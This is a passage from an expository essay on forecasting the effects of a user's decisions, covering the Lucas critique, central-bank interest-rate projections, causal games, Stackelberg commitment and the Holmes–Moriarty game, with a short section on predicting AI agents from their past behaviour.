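No simple correction for temporary policies would solve this, because households spend less of a rebate if it is temporary, while firms respond more strongly to a tax credit if it is temporary. Lucas considers a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had earlier studied such credits, implicitly assuming that firms regarded any change in the credit as permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit, so that firms hurry to invest before it ends. Lucas calculated that introducing a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one would raise investment about 4.5 times as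 much as the assumption of permanence implied, although he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce this figure somewhat.

### What Lucas thought could still be forecast

The models that Lucas criticised had this general form:

next state of the economy = F(current state, *x*, θ, random shocks)

Here *x* is government policy and θ is a set of numbers that describe how people behave, such as how much they spend out of each extra pound. Economists estimated θ from past data, then entered different values of *x* to compare policies. Lucas objected that θ itself depends on the rule that generates *x*, because people take that rule into account when they decide what to do. The exogenous-input design has the same form as these models, and the same objection applies to it.

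His main target was the belief that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Past data did show output rising with inflation. Lucas explains this with sellers who see their own price rise but cannot tell whether demand for their product has increased or all prices are going up. They attribute a share of any unexpected rise to their own product, and produce more:

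share = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general price level, and σ² how much the general level varies around what people expected. If the two are equal, sellers attribute half of a surprise to their own product. Suppose a government then tries to raise output with frequent bursts of inflation, which make σ² nine times as large. The share falls to a tenth, so each burst now has only a fifth of its former effect. Inflation that everybody expects does nothing for output at all.

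A model's accurate forecasts are little evidence that it can predict how people will respond to a new policy rule. Forecasters in the 1970s often re-estimated their models and adjusted them for recent errors, and Lucas thought this worked well for forecasting the next few quarters. Such success shows only that a model can forecast people's behaviour under existing policy. An AI system's high score in a forecasting tournament has the same limitation if most of the questions are about situations in which no user has adopted a new rule.

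Lucas thought that economists still have some hope of forecasting how behaviour will adjust if a government changes its rule after full discussion and people understand the change. If the government instead makes a series of unexplained decisions, people will discover the pattern slowly and unevenly, and nobody can say when. He wrote that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

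Other economists objected that this advice fails by its own standard. Comparing two permanent rules assumes that people expect the new rule to last for ever, even though they have just seen the government replace the old one. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, therefore proposes to model how policy makers choose, and says this can improve forecasts. But if a predictor worked out what the government will choose, the government could no longer treat its choice as an independent input that it can vary freely.

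### How central banks forecast around their own decisions

A central bank influences inflation mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. When it forecasts inflation two or three years ahead, it has to assume something about its own future rates, so its forecasts are a long-running trial of the exogenous-input design with the user's decision as the input. Galí (2010), in *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?*, distinguishes three practices:

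- *Constant rate*: the bank assumes that it will leave its rate where it is.
- *Market path*: it assumes the future rates that financial markets expect.
- *Own path*: it assumes the rates that it expects to set.

When Galí wrote *Constant Interest Rate Projections without the Curse of Indeterminacy* (2008), the Australian and Swiss central banks based their projections on a constant interest rate, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan used the market path, and the central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden used their own paths. According to the paper, the Bank of England had based its main projections on a constant rate until August 2004.

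A constant rate looks like an ideal input, because it is precise and the bank could carry it out. Galí shows that it may not be enough to produce a forecast. His basic model has two equations:

*y* = E[*y*′] − (*i* − E[π′]) / σ

π = βE[π′] + κ*y* + *u*

*y* is output, π is inflation and *i* is the interest rate, each measured as a deviation from its normal level. A prime marks next quarter's value, and E[ ] means the value people expect. The symbol σ now describes how strongly spending responds to interest rates, β is again a discount factor, and κ describes how strongly prices respond to output. In the first equation, people spend less now if the *real* interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) is high. In the second, firms raise prices faster if they expect inflation, if output is high, or if their costs jump by *u*.

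### Why a fixed path leaves inflation open

Suppose there is no jump in costs and the bank keeps its rate at the normal level whatever happens, so that *u* and *i* are both zero. Output and inflation could simply stay normal too. To see whether anything else is possible, suppose inflation starts at some other level π and people expect both inflation and output to shrink to a fraction λ of their present values each quarter. Substituting λπ for E[π′] and λ*y* for E[*y*′] gives

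*y*(1 − λ) = λπ/σ and π(1 − βλ) = κ*y*

Combining the two, π and *y* cancel out and leave

(1 − λ)(1 − βλ) = κλ/σ

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the left side falls from 1 to 0 and the right side rises from 0, so the two sides are equal at exactly one value in between. With the numbers Galí uses for illustration (β = 0.99, σ = 1, κ = 0.1), that value is about 0.73. Because π has cancelled out, inflation can start at any level. If people expect it to start one point above normal and fade by 27 per cent a quarter, the real interest rate falls, spending rises, and firms raise prices by just enough to produce the inflation people expected. Expecting it to start two points above normal or three below would be equally self-fulfilling, so the fixed path is consistent with infinitely many forecasts.

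A bank that reacts to inflation can rule these out. If it sets *i* = φπ, the condition becomes

(1 − λ)(1 − βλ) = κ(λ − φ)/σ

When φ is greater than 1, the right side is negative for every λ between 0 and 1, while the left side is positive, so no such path exists. Galí treats it as well established that this leaves only one outcome. The bank has to raise its rate by more than any rise in inflation, and the public has to know that it would.

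This result shows that the predictor cannot treat the bank's path as an independent input. The bank can enter any path it likes, but that path does not determine the rest of the forecast.

The result depends on people's expectations being consistent with the model. If people assumed that inflation would continue at last year's rate, a fixed path would lead to a single forecast. But whoever builds the predictor would have to decide which description of people is more accurate, and that is the kind of question the design was meant to avoid.

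### One path, three forecasts

The bank could instead follow a rule that reacts to events but happens to produce the path it wants. Galí describes three such rules. For a rate that stays at its normal level, they are:

- *Surprises*: *i* = φπ + *v*. The public expects the bank's usual rule, and each quarter the bank adds an unexpected amount *v* that cancels its usual response.
- *Growth rule*: *i* = γ(π + σΔ*y*). The bank reacts to inflation and to the change in output, Δ*y*.
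- *Real-rate rule*: *i* = γ(π + *r*), where *r* is last quarter's real interest rate.

In the last two rules, γ can be any number above 1, yet a bank that reacts this strongly never changes its rate. Under the growth rule, the model's first equation implies that E[*i*′] = γ*i*. If γ is 2 and the rate were one point above normal today, people would have to expect it to be two points above normal next quarter, four the quarter after, and so on without limit. Galí excludes such paths, so the rate must stay at its normal level. The same argument works for the real-rate rule. In both cases, the rate stays at its normal level because of what people believe the bank would do if something else happened.

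To compare the forecasts, Galí supposes that firms' costs jump and that the jump then halves every quarter. He scales it so that inflation, at a yearly rate, would initially rise by one point under the bank's usual rule, *i* = 1.5π. He shows the results as curves, and solving his equations with the same values gives these figures:

| Bank's behaviour | Interest rate at first | Inflation at first | Inflation a quarter later | Output at first |
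|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | +1.5 points | +1.00 | +0.50 | −0.5% |
| Surprises | unchanged | +1.15 | +0.58 | −0.1% |
| Growth rule | unchanged | +0.81 | +0.19 | −0.2% |
| Real-rate rule | unchanged | 0.00 | −0.41 | −0.8% |

The last three rows have the same current and future interest rates but differ even in whether inflation will be above or below normal next quarter. Galí explains that the same path of interest rates can occur with different combinations of real rates and expected inflation. The growth rule and the real-rate rule each pick out one of the infinitely many paths that a constant rate allows.

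The surprises are the least believable of the three, because the bank has to surprise people in the same direction quarter after quarter. Galí accepts that people would notice if this lasted long enough. He also repeated the exercise, with four kinds of shock, in a larger model that other economists had estimated on US data. The forecasts generally differed widely there too, often by a percentage point or more.

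The predictor again has to model people, because the forecast depends on what the public believes the bank would do. The bank, as the user, can remove the ambiguity by entering a rule that includes what it would do in circumstances it doesn't expect. Galí draws this conclusion, and then asks why a bank would base its projections on any rule other than the one it follows. One reason is that it may be considering a new rule, and a predictor could help it compare the two in the way Lucas recommended.

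The user also cannot avoid the problem by fixing decisions for only the next few years. In his earlier note, Galí points out that a bank which holds its rate constant for a while must eventually return to some rule, and that people who look ahead will respond to that rule now. The forecast for next year can therefore depend on what the bank will do after the forecast ends.

### Whether users know their own rule

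Central banks are better placed than most users to state a rule, because they employ economists and publish the reasons for their decisions. But Brzoza-Brzezina and Kot (2008), in *The Relativity Theory Revisited*, report that few banks at the time published a path for their own interest rates. Banks feared that the public would take the path as a promise, and those that decide by committee struggled to agree on one.

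A committee can agree on an action without having a rule. Suppose five of nine members vote to leave the interest rate unchanged, three because they expect inflation to fall and two because they fear a recession. If inflation stays high, all five may change their minds if the economy grows strongly, but they may split if it weakens. The vote shows what today's rate is, but no member could say with confidence what the committee would do in either case.

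Brzoza-Brzezina and Kot say that no rule, however complicated, describes a central bank's behaviour exactly, and their own model adds a random error to the bank's decisions. In that model, the public does not know the bank's rule, so it estimates one from the last 80 periods of unemployment, inflation and interest rates. As a rough solution, a predictor could estimate its user's rule in the same way. This would bring back a crude model of the user, but with the advantage that it uses the same record from which the public forms its beliefs.

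The estimate is least useful when the user wants to do something new. A firm that has never held a regular sale has no record of how it would behave if the first one went badly. Its owner could settle that by deciding now and automating the sale. But customers will respond to the rule they think the firm follows, and they may need to see several January sales before they learn the actual rule.

### Decisions too small to change anyone's mind

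Hardly anybody could use the exogenous-input design if every forecast needed a complete rule. Leeper and Zha (2002), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, argue that many decisions don't lead people to rethink which rule they face. They divide the effect of a decision into a *direct effect*, which assumes people keep their beliefs about the rule, and an *expectations-formation effect*, which comes from people changing those beliefs. Lucas was concerned with the expectations-formation effect. They call an intervention "modest" if its direct effect lies within two standard deviations of the normal variation.

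Leeper and Zha first studied a simulated economy in which the central bank switches at random between slow and fast growth of the money supply. The public cannot see which policy is in force and has to infer it from the bank's actions. In this economy, they compared two ways of adding the same total amount of extra money growth. In one, the bank added a surprise of two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. In the other, it added a surprise of eight standard deviations in each of four months and then stopped.

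When the two policies were far apart, at roughly 3 and 13 per cent money growth a year, the small but lasting surprises changed beliefs much more than the large burst did. By the end, the public saw only a 4 per cent chance that the slow policy was still in force, and the change in beliefs had lowered output by 3.5 standard deviations. The large burst convinced people almost at once that the policy had changed, but they changed their minds again as soon as it ended, and the effect after four years was only 0.17 standard deviations. When Leeper and Zha instead based the two policies loosely on US history, at about 6 and 9 per cent, neither pattern had much effect through beliefs.

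They then applied the test to American data. In September 1990 the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was 8.2 per cent. Holding it there for four years would have had a direct effect on output of about seven standard deviations, so a forecast based on that assumption fails the test badly. Some central banks were publishing constant-rate projections of this kind, though usually for shorter periods. Modestly higher rates held for only four months passed the test, but still raised the estimated chance of a recession in 1991 to 53 per cent, compared with 27 per cent on the path the Federal Reserve actually took.

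For a modest decision, the action alone may be enough input for the predictor, and a loss of independence or a return of human models need not harm the forecast much. A firm that cuts a price for one week can probably rely on its old sales figures, but it should be more careful with a 5 per cent cut that it intends to keep for years.

The test can miss important cases. If the public already suspects a policy change, a small but lasting action can shift beliefs considerably even though its direct effect looks harmless. Leeper and Zha also leave out credible announcements, which might change beliefs before the user has done anything. For example, a firm's promise to match any competitor's price from now on could matter more to its customers than any single price it has charged.

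The historical evidence on how much the Lucas critique matters is mixed. Leeper and Zha estimated the effects of US monetary policy from 1959 to 1998 and in three shorter samples from those years, and found very similar results. They conclude that either the policy rule had not changed or the different rules were too similar to tell apart. This is some reassurance for routine forecasts. But all four samples start in 1959 and overlap heavily, which makes similar results more likely, and none covers only the years after the fight against inflation began in 1979. Keynesian economists who looked for shifts in behaviour during the 1970s also generally concluded that high inflation and unemployment had other causes. Neither finding contradicts Lucas, who said that behaviour would change when people faced a substantially different rule. If governments seldom adopt such a rule, the data will contain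 few examples of the change, and a predictor trained on that data will have had little chance to learn it.

### When the third party is an AI agent

Some of the parties who respond to a user's rule may be AI systems, such as an agent that sets a rival's prices. Even if these systems are more consistent than people, there are strict limits to how well their past behaviour can predict what they will do under a new rule. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that such limits exist even for an ideally competent agent.

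They assume that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's choices in the conditions where an observer has seen it act. The observer sees the choices and their results but not the model. The question is whether the observer can rule out any choice the agent might make in new conditions.

One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the patients seen so far, A works for 40 per cent and B for 60 per cent. Only 40 per cent of these patients have good blood pressure, and among them A works for half and B for everyone. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Nobody has observed what either treatment does for the other 60 per cent of patients once their blood pressure improves, so B's better record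 does not settle which treatment is now better. One model that fits all the observations predicts that B would work for 80 per cent of patients and A for 20 per cent. Another fits equally well but predicts 40 per cent for B and 80 per cent for A. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

The observer can rule out A only if B's worst case is better than A's best case. In the worst case, B works only for the 40 per cent of patients who had good blood pressure and responded to it. In the best case, A works for the corresponding 20 per cent and for all of the 60 per cent whose response is unknown, which makes 80 per cent, so the observer can't rule it out. If 90 per cent of the original patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B's worst case would be 90 per cent and A's best case 55, and the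 observer could be sure the AI would choose B. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new conditions were already common in the past.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that knows that something has changed but not how. An observer can't rule out any choice by such an agent, however much of its past behaviour is on record. Observing the agent in several environments helps when the change is specific, but prediction gets harder if the observer allows for imperfect choices or a hidden goal. These theorems cover only what can be inferred from behaviour. Someone who could examine the agent's internal workings, or run a copy of it under the new conditions, might do much better.

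The result shows that the predictor in effect still needs a human model, because it has to represent how a decision maker understands the world, even though the decision maker is a machine. This resembles Lucas's point about citizens. The record may exclude some responses by the rival's agent if the firm keeps its prices within a range the agent has often met, but it excludes none if the agent learns only that the firm has changed its pricing policy. The firm could make the agent more predictable by publishing its new rule, but the rival could then exploit the exact policy.

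## When a rival sees the decision before choosing

A rival can exploit a firm's published price, but publishing can also help the firm, because the rival's most profitable response may benefit both of them. The question "what will we earn if we raise our price?" is therefore incomplete until the user says who will learn of the increase, and when. A decision is *visible* if a third party learns of it in time to adapt to it, and *hidden* otherwise.

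### One price increase, two answers

Two firms, A and B, sell similar products and have no costs, so each simply wants as much revenue as possible. Pindyck (2009), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory*, uses the following demand curves, where *a* is A's price and *b* is B's:

A's sales = 12 − 2*a* + *b*

B's sales = 12 − 2*b* + *a*

Each firm loses two sales for every dollar it adds to its own price and gains one for every dollar its rival adds. A's revenue is *a*(12 − 2*a* + *b*), which is highest when *a* = 3 + *b*/4, so this is A's best response to B's price. Likewise, B's best response is *b* = 3 + *a*/4. Both equations hold only when each firm charges $4, so that is the equilibrium. Each firm then sells 8 units and earns $32.

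Suppose A charges $4 and asks a predictor what would happen if it charged $4.29. If the predictor holds B's price at $4, it forecasts that A will sell 7.43 units and earn $31.84, which is less than A earns at $4. Based on this method, A should not change its price at all, because $4 is its best response when B charges $4.

If B sees the new price before choosing its own, its best response is 3 + 4.29/4, or about $4.07. A then sells 7.5 units and earns $32.14, so the increase is worth making. The new price is also the best A can choose, because A's revenue once B's response is included is *a*(15 − 1.75*a*), which is highest at 15/3.5, or about 4.29.

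| A's price | B's price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| $4.29 | $4.00 (held fixed) | $31.84 | $33.14 |
| $4.29 | $4.07 (best response) | $32.14 | $33.15 |
| $6.00 | $6.00 (assumed to match) | $36.00 | $36.00 |
| $6.00 | $4.50 (best response) | $27.00 | $40.50 |

Holding B's price fixed therefore reverses the advice. Assuming B will match an increase is a worse mistake, because it makes $6 look like an excellent price when B would undercut it and leave A with $27.

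B gains more from A's increase than A does. According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the firm that moves second has a significant advantage when firms with differentiated products set prices in turn. A would rather choose after B than before it, but going first still earns A more than choosing at the same time.

### Causal games

In the earlier launch example, do(launch) removed the influence of demand on the launch and left every other relationship unchanged. If a causal diagram has no arrow from A's price to B's, do(*a* = 4.29) likewise leaves B at $4. That prediction is correct if the increase is hidden from B, but wrong if B sees it before setting its own price.

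Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about causality in games*, developed *causal games* to handle both cases. A causal game is a causal diagram in which some variables are decisions and others are the parties' payoffs. In its fuller, "mechanised" form, each decision also has a variable for its *decision rule*, which describes how the party chooses given what it can observe. Arrows can run from one party's rule to another's, because B's best rule may depend on A's. Ordinary causal models usually assume that the mechanisms behind different variables are independent, but Hammond and colleagues point out that games break this assumption.

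The model allows two kinds of intervention. A *pre-policy* intervention sets the decision rule, while a *post-policy* intervention sets the decision itself after everyone has chosen a rule. *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains that the other parties know about a pre-policy intervention before they choose their own rules. They don't know about a post-policy one, so they carry on as before. If the decision is hidden from the other parties, the predictor solves the original game and then changes the decision. If they can see the decision before choosing, the predictor changes the game before solving it.

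Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market. A worker, who is as likely to be hard-working as lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes whether the worker went, but not whether the worker is lazy, and decides whether to offer a job. The game has several equilibria, worth 5, 4 or 3.5 to the worker. Suppose somebody forces the worker to attend, and the hiring system has no information that attendance was forced. Its rule then stays the same, and the worker's expected payoff could be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5. The −1.5 comes from an equilibrium in which nobody attends and the system would reject graduates.

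If a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the system has this information, attendance no longer indicates who is hard-working. The system's best rule is then to offer everyone a job, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25 whichever equilibrium came before. If instead every worker had to attend and the system had that information, attendance would again be uninformative and the system would hire everyone. The payoff would then be 3.5, the top of the range for the hidden order.

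A decision is visible to a rival if the rival knows about it when choosing, regardless of the order of events. If A changes its price on Monday and B sets its own on Friday without having heard about the change, A's decision is hidden. If A signs a binding contract today to charge $4.29 next month, and B reads the contract before choosing, the decision is visible to B even though A hasn't charged anyone the new price yet.

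### Fixing a price and fixing a pricing rule

The example of the two firms also shows why the user has to say whether an input is a single action or a policy rule. Suppose A publishes a promise to match B's price, and a program adjusts A's price automatically. When B raises its price by a dollar, A's price rises by a dollar too, so B's sales are 12 − 2*b* + *b*, or 12 − *b*. B's revenue is highest at a price of $6, so both firms charge $6 and earn $36.

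A predictor given only A's price of $6 forecasts $27 for A, because B's best response to a fixed price of $6 is $4.50. A charges $6 in both cases, but under the rule B knows that if it cut its price, A would cut its price too. The central bank's constant interest rate was ambiguous in the same way.

B also has to know about the rule. If B doesn't know about it and expects A to charge $4, B charges $4, the program copies that price, and A earns the usual $32.

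### Several changes, seen by different people

A real decision often has parts that different people know about. A firm might announce a new list price to everyone, tell its best customers about a discount, and tell only its bank that it is short of cash. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the model so that each party can be aware of a different subset of the interventions. Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

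1. For each party, list the changes that it knows about.
2. Apply those changes to the game, find an equilibrium, and keep the decision rule that the party uses in it.
3. Put all the parties' rules together, apply every change, including the ones that some parties didn't know about, and work out what happens.

Suppose A announces a price of $4.29 but secretly gives customers a discount that lowers it to $4.02. B knows only about the announcement, so the second step gives B a price of $4.07. The third step also applies the discount, so A sells about 8.04 units at $4.02 and earns $32.29, 15 cents more than if it had charged $4.29. If B had known about the discount, it would have had no reason to charge as much as $4.07.

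The list in the first step is the useful part of this method for a user. A predictor can't predict B's response from "we announce $4.29 and charge $4.02" unless the input also specifies which of the two prices B has seen.

### When a worse action pays

Mishra and colleagues use commitment as one application. In their example, a leader chooses between two actions, here called Top and Bottom, and a follower chooses between Left and Right. The leader's payoffs are:

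| | Follower chooses Left | Follower chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses Top | 2 | 4 |
| Leader chooses Bottom | 1 | 3 |

The leader gets one point less from Bottom than from Top, whatever the follower does. The follower prefers Left if the leader chooses Top, and Right if the leader chooses Bottom. So if neither can see the other's choice, the leader chooses Top, the follower chooses Left, and the leader gets 2.

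If the leader commits to Bottom and the follower knows this, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 3. The leader does better with the worse action because of how the follower responds to it. If the leader commits to Bottom in secret, the follower still chooses Left and the leader gets 1. (The paper's text gives 2 here, but its table gives 1.) A predictor that held the follower's choice fixed would never recommend Bottom, whichever choice it assumed.

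The leader can do even better by committing to a probability of choosing each option. If it tosses a coin to choose between Top and Bottom, and the follower knows this but not the result, the follower chooses Right and the leader averages 3.5. Choosing Top two-thirds of the time raises the average to 3.67, as long as the follower still chooses Right. Security planners use the same idea. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) describes the problem of finding the best patrol schedule for a defender to commit to when an attacker may observe the schedule before deciding where to strike.

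### What the predictor still needs to know

When B can see A's price and the price is binding, the predictor can still treat it as an independent input. B's best response depends only on that price, so B doesn't need to work out how A's managers think. The predictor can therefore leave A's managers out of its model, which it could not do if B had to choose first and guess what A would charge.

The predictor has to model B unless A is content with the price that does best in the worst case, but the model can be crude. In the pricing example, it is an incentive model consisting of the equation *b* = 3 + *a*/4, and it assumes nothing about B's managers except that they want revenue.

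The model has to be more detailed if B treats A's price as evidence about the market. Suppose A has just paid for a survey of the whole market. B may take A's increase as a sign that demand is strong, and raise its own price by more than the equation predicts. The predictor should still treat the increase as an intervention, but it must also predict what B will infer from it, and B doesn't know that A was only comparing options. In the job market, the public lottery stopped the hiring system from making such inferences. It would do the same for B if A chose its price that way.

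### Whether the commitment holds

The calculations for A as leader belong to a branch of game theory named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. According to *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021), the leader must be able to commit to a strategy and cannot undo it once announced. Without that commitment, A would have a reason to secretly discount the price that persuaded B to raise its own, because once B has set its price at $4.07, A's best response is $4.02.

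If B expects this, the announcement has little effect. B would respond to the $4.02 it expects with a price just above $4, A would then want to charge slightly less than $4.02, and so on until both prices are back at $4. A printed catalogue or a contract with a large customer might convince B that the price will last. A press release probably wouldn't, and the predictor would then have to estimate how much B believes it.

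Even with a firm commitment, B may not respond. Moving from $4 to $4.07 earns B only about one extra cent on revenue of $33, so a busy manager could reasonably leave the price alone. But A gains from its own increase only if B raises its price by about 4 cents, just over half of B's best response, so A's result depends on a choice that hardly matters to B. A theory of what B *should* do is weak evidence here, and a record of how B has reacted to earlier increases would probably be more useful.

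### Whether anyone knows the rival's payoffs

To use the equation for B's response, A or its predictor also needs the correct demand curve for B. Pindyck examines what happens when each firm knows its own demand curve but misjudges how sensitive its rival's customers are to price. In one case, both firms lose four sales for each dollar they add to their own price, but each thinks its rival loses only two. If they set prices at the same time, each expects the other to charge $4, but both charge $2 and earn $12. If they had known the truth, they would have charged $1.71 and earned $11.75, so the mistake helps both slightly by keeping their prices up.

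This kind of mistake is more costly for a firm that leads. Suppose A's customers are as before, but B's are twice as sensitive to B's price as A believes. B's best response becomes *b* = (12 + *a*)/8, so B answers A's price of $4.29 with $2.04, and A earns $23.42. A's best public price would have been $3.60, which would have earned it $24.30. If both firms had known the true demand curves and chosen at the same time, A would have earned $24.27. Compared with that, leading with the correct model of B gains A about 3 cents, while leading with the wrong one loses it 85 cents.

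In practice, someone has to estimate these payoffs. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* notes that for an airport patrol, they include the attacker's reward for destroying part of the building. A rival's sales figures are easier to get, and its past reactions are easier still, but a rival that knows A relies on its past reactions can exploit this. Suppose that each time A raised its price, B raised its own by half as much. A predictor that expects this to continue would recommend that A charge $4.67 and would forecast revenue of $32.67. B could then charge $4.17, its true best response, and earn $34.72. A would earn $31.89, less than if it had left its price unchanged.

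### Whether there is only one response

B has exactly one best response to each price, so the forecast is a single number. In other games, the follower may be indifferent between two responses that give the leader very different payoffs. Suppose the follower in the commitment example earns 1 for choosing Left against Top, 2 for choosing Right against Bottom, and nothing otherwise. When the leader chooses Top two-thirds of the time, Left and Right are equally good for the follower, but the leader gets 3.67 on average if the follower chooses Right and 1.67 if it chooses Left.

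*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) explains that the most widely used solution assumes the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. A cautious leader can avoid relying on that assumption by choosing Top 65 per cent of the time. The follower then strictly prefers Right, and the leader still gets 3.65.

Prediction is harder with several followers, because they also respond to each other. Suppose A commits to letting other firms use its charging plug for free, and B and C must each decide whether to adopt it. Each earns 3 if both adopt it and 1 if neither does, while a firm that adopts it alone earns nothing. Both adopting and neither adopting are equilibria, so A can't tell whether its plug will become the standard, even though its commitment is visible and binding and everyone's payoffs are known. To predict that, the predictor needs information about what B and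 C expect of each other, which may depend on their history or on which of them speaks first at a trade fair. Finding a particular equilibrium among the followers can also be computationally hard, according to *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games*.

The algorithm of Mishra and colleagues picks one equilibrium when there are several, so a single run could predict that everyone will adopt the plug and omit the alternative. Hammond and colleagues instead define the answer to a causal question as a set, with one entry for each equilibrium. A can then check whether the free licence leaves it better off in every equilibrium, which is a safer basis for a decision than a forecast based on only one. If it doesn't, A may be able to change its offer so that it does. For example, A could promise compensation of 2 to any firm that adopts the plug when the other doesn't. Adopting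 would then be each firm's best choice whatever the other did, so both would adopt and A would never have to pay.

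## When each side tries to predict the other

A price or a free licence that everyone can see spares the other firms from guessing. A rival that has to choose first, or at the same moment as the user, can only guess what the user will do. The most serious argument against the exogenous-input design starts from that guess:

1. A rival that cannot see the user's decision acts on a guess about it.
2. The guess rests on the rival's picture of the user, and a well-informed rival knows that the user consults a predictor.
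3. To predict the rival, the predictor has to reproduce the guess, so it has to model the user.
4. A predictor that models the user has already worked out the user's decision, so the user can no longer enter that decision as a free input.

If all four steps hold, the predictor models humans again and the user's decision is no longer independent, so the design fails in both ways. This happens in ordinary competition, even when no software has been copied.

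How much each side's guess about the other matters depends on the game. In the pricing example, B's best response rises by only 25 cents for every dollar it expects A to charge. A predictor that misjudged B's guess by 50 cents would misjudge B's price by about 12 cents, so it could do well enough with a very rough idea of what B expects A to charge. The argument is much stronger when one side wants to be wherever the other is.

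### Holmes and Moriarty

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts a 1928 thesis in which the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. Morgenstern illustrated this with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. His enemy Moriarty sees him go and hires a train to follow. Holmes's train stops only at Canterbury before Dover, so each man has to choose between the two stations without knowing the other's choice. If they choose the same one, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

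Holmes might get off at Canterbury because Moriarty expects him at Dover. But Moriarty can foresee this and stop at Canterbury. Holmes should then stay on to Dover, but Moriarty can foresee that too. Morgenstern thought that only an arbitrary decision could end this chain of reasoning.

He and the mathematician John von Neumann later found a better answer. In their 1944 book on game theory they gave each outcome a value for Moriarty, and assumed that Holmes wants that value to be as low as possible:

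| | Holmes gets off at Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 for catching Holmes at either station. He loses 50 if Holmes reaches Dover safely and leaves the country, and gets nothing if Holmes survives but is still in England. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *p*, his average result is

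100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) if Holmes chooses Dover, and 100(1 − *p*) if Holmes chooses Canterbury.

The two are equal when *p* is 3/5, and Moriarty then averages 40 whatever Holmes does. By the same calculation, Holmes should go to Dover with probability 2/5, which keeps Moriarty's average at 40 whatever Moriarty does. Neither man would gain from knowing the other's odds, so neither has to guess any more.

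Holmes and Moriarty meet with probability 3/5 × 2/5 + 2/5 × 3/5, or 48 per cent. According to Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*, the book describes Holmes as 48 per cent dead when his train leaves Victoria station. In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty goes on to Dover, which is the most likely of the four combinations, at 36 per cent.

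### Whether the last step follows

Suppose Holmes has a predictor and asks it about each station in turn. Its answers depend on what Moriarty expects Holmes to do. That expectation is a fact about Moriarty, and it doesn't change when Holmes gets off the train. The predictor can therefore keep it the same when Holmes enters "Canterbury" and then "Dover", as it would for any hidden decision. If Moriarty is following the 1944 solution, Holmes learns that his chance of meeting Moriarty is 40 per cent at Canterbury and 60 per cent at Dover.

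So the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. The predictor needs human models again, because it has to model what the rival believes about the user, but the user can still set the decision independently.

The predictor needs Moriarty's model of Holmes, including its mistakes. If Moriarty thinks that Holmes is a timid man who always gets off at the first stop, the predictor needs only that one sentence about Holmes, however complicated he really is. A rival that has hired the user's former head of sales will have a far better model of the user, and a predictor that reproduces it will contain a good model of the user's managers. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation then applies to the people the design was supposed to protect.

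Independence fails if the rival guesses well enough that his guess varies with the decision. Suppose Moriarty has studied Holmes for years and can predict, nine times out of ten, where his reasoning will lead. If Holmes reasons in his usual way, he has about a 90 per cent chance of meeting Moriarty at whichever station he picks. A predictor that held Moriarty's destination fixed would greatly underestimate that chance for at least one of the stations. Holmes can restore independence by tossing a coin on the train to choose his station. Moriarty can't predict the toss, so his destination no longer varies with Holmes's choice, and he is right half the time. A hidden decision is therefore a free input only if the user makes it in a way that the rival can't predict.

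In the second step of the argument, Moriarty may know which predictor Holmes uses and have a copy of it. If the predictor told Holmes that Moriarty would go to Dover, Holmes would get off at Canterbury. Moriarty would foresee this and stop at Canterbury too, so the forecast would be false. A forecast of Canterbury fails in the same way. Only "Dover, with probability 3/5" can be right, but it doesn't help Holmes choose, since his average result is the same at both stations. If he settled the tie by always getting off at Canterbury, Moriarty could foresee that as well. Holmes therefore has to enter a lottery with the right odds as his policy rule, and then actually hold the lottery.

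### Learning to predict a rival from its record

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution requires each player to know what every outcome is worth to the other. Firms seldom know this about their rivals, but they can watch what their rivals do. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games players cannot learn to predict each other by watching each other's actions.

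Their example is a game in which two people each show heads or tails on a penny once a day. If the pennies match, B buys A a treat, and if they don't, A buys B one. The treat is an ice cream cone for two heads, a milk shake for two tails, and a coke or a bag of chips when the pennies differ. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

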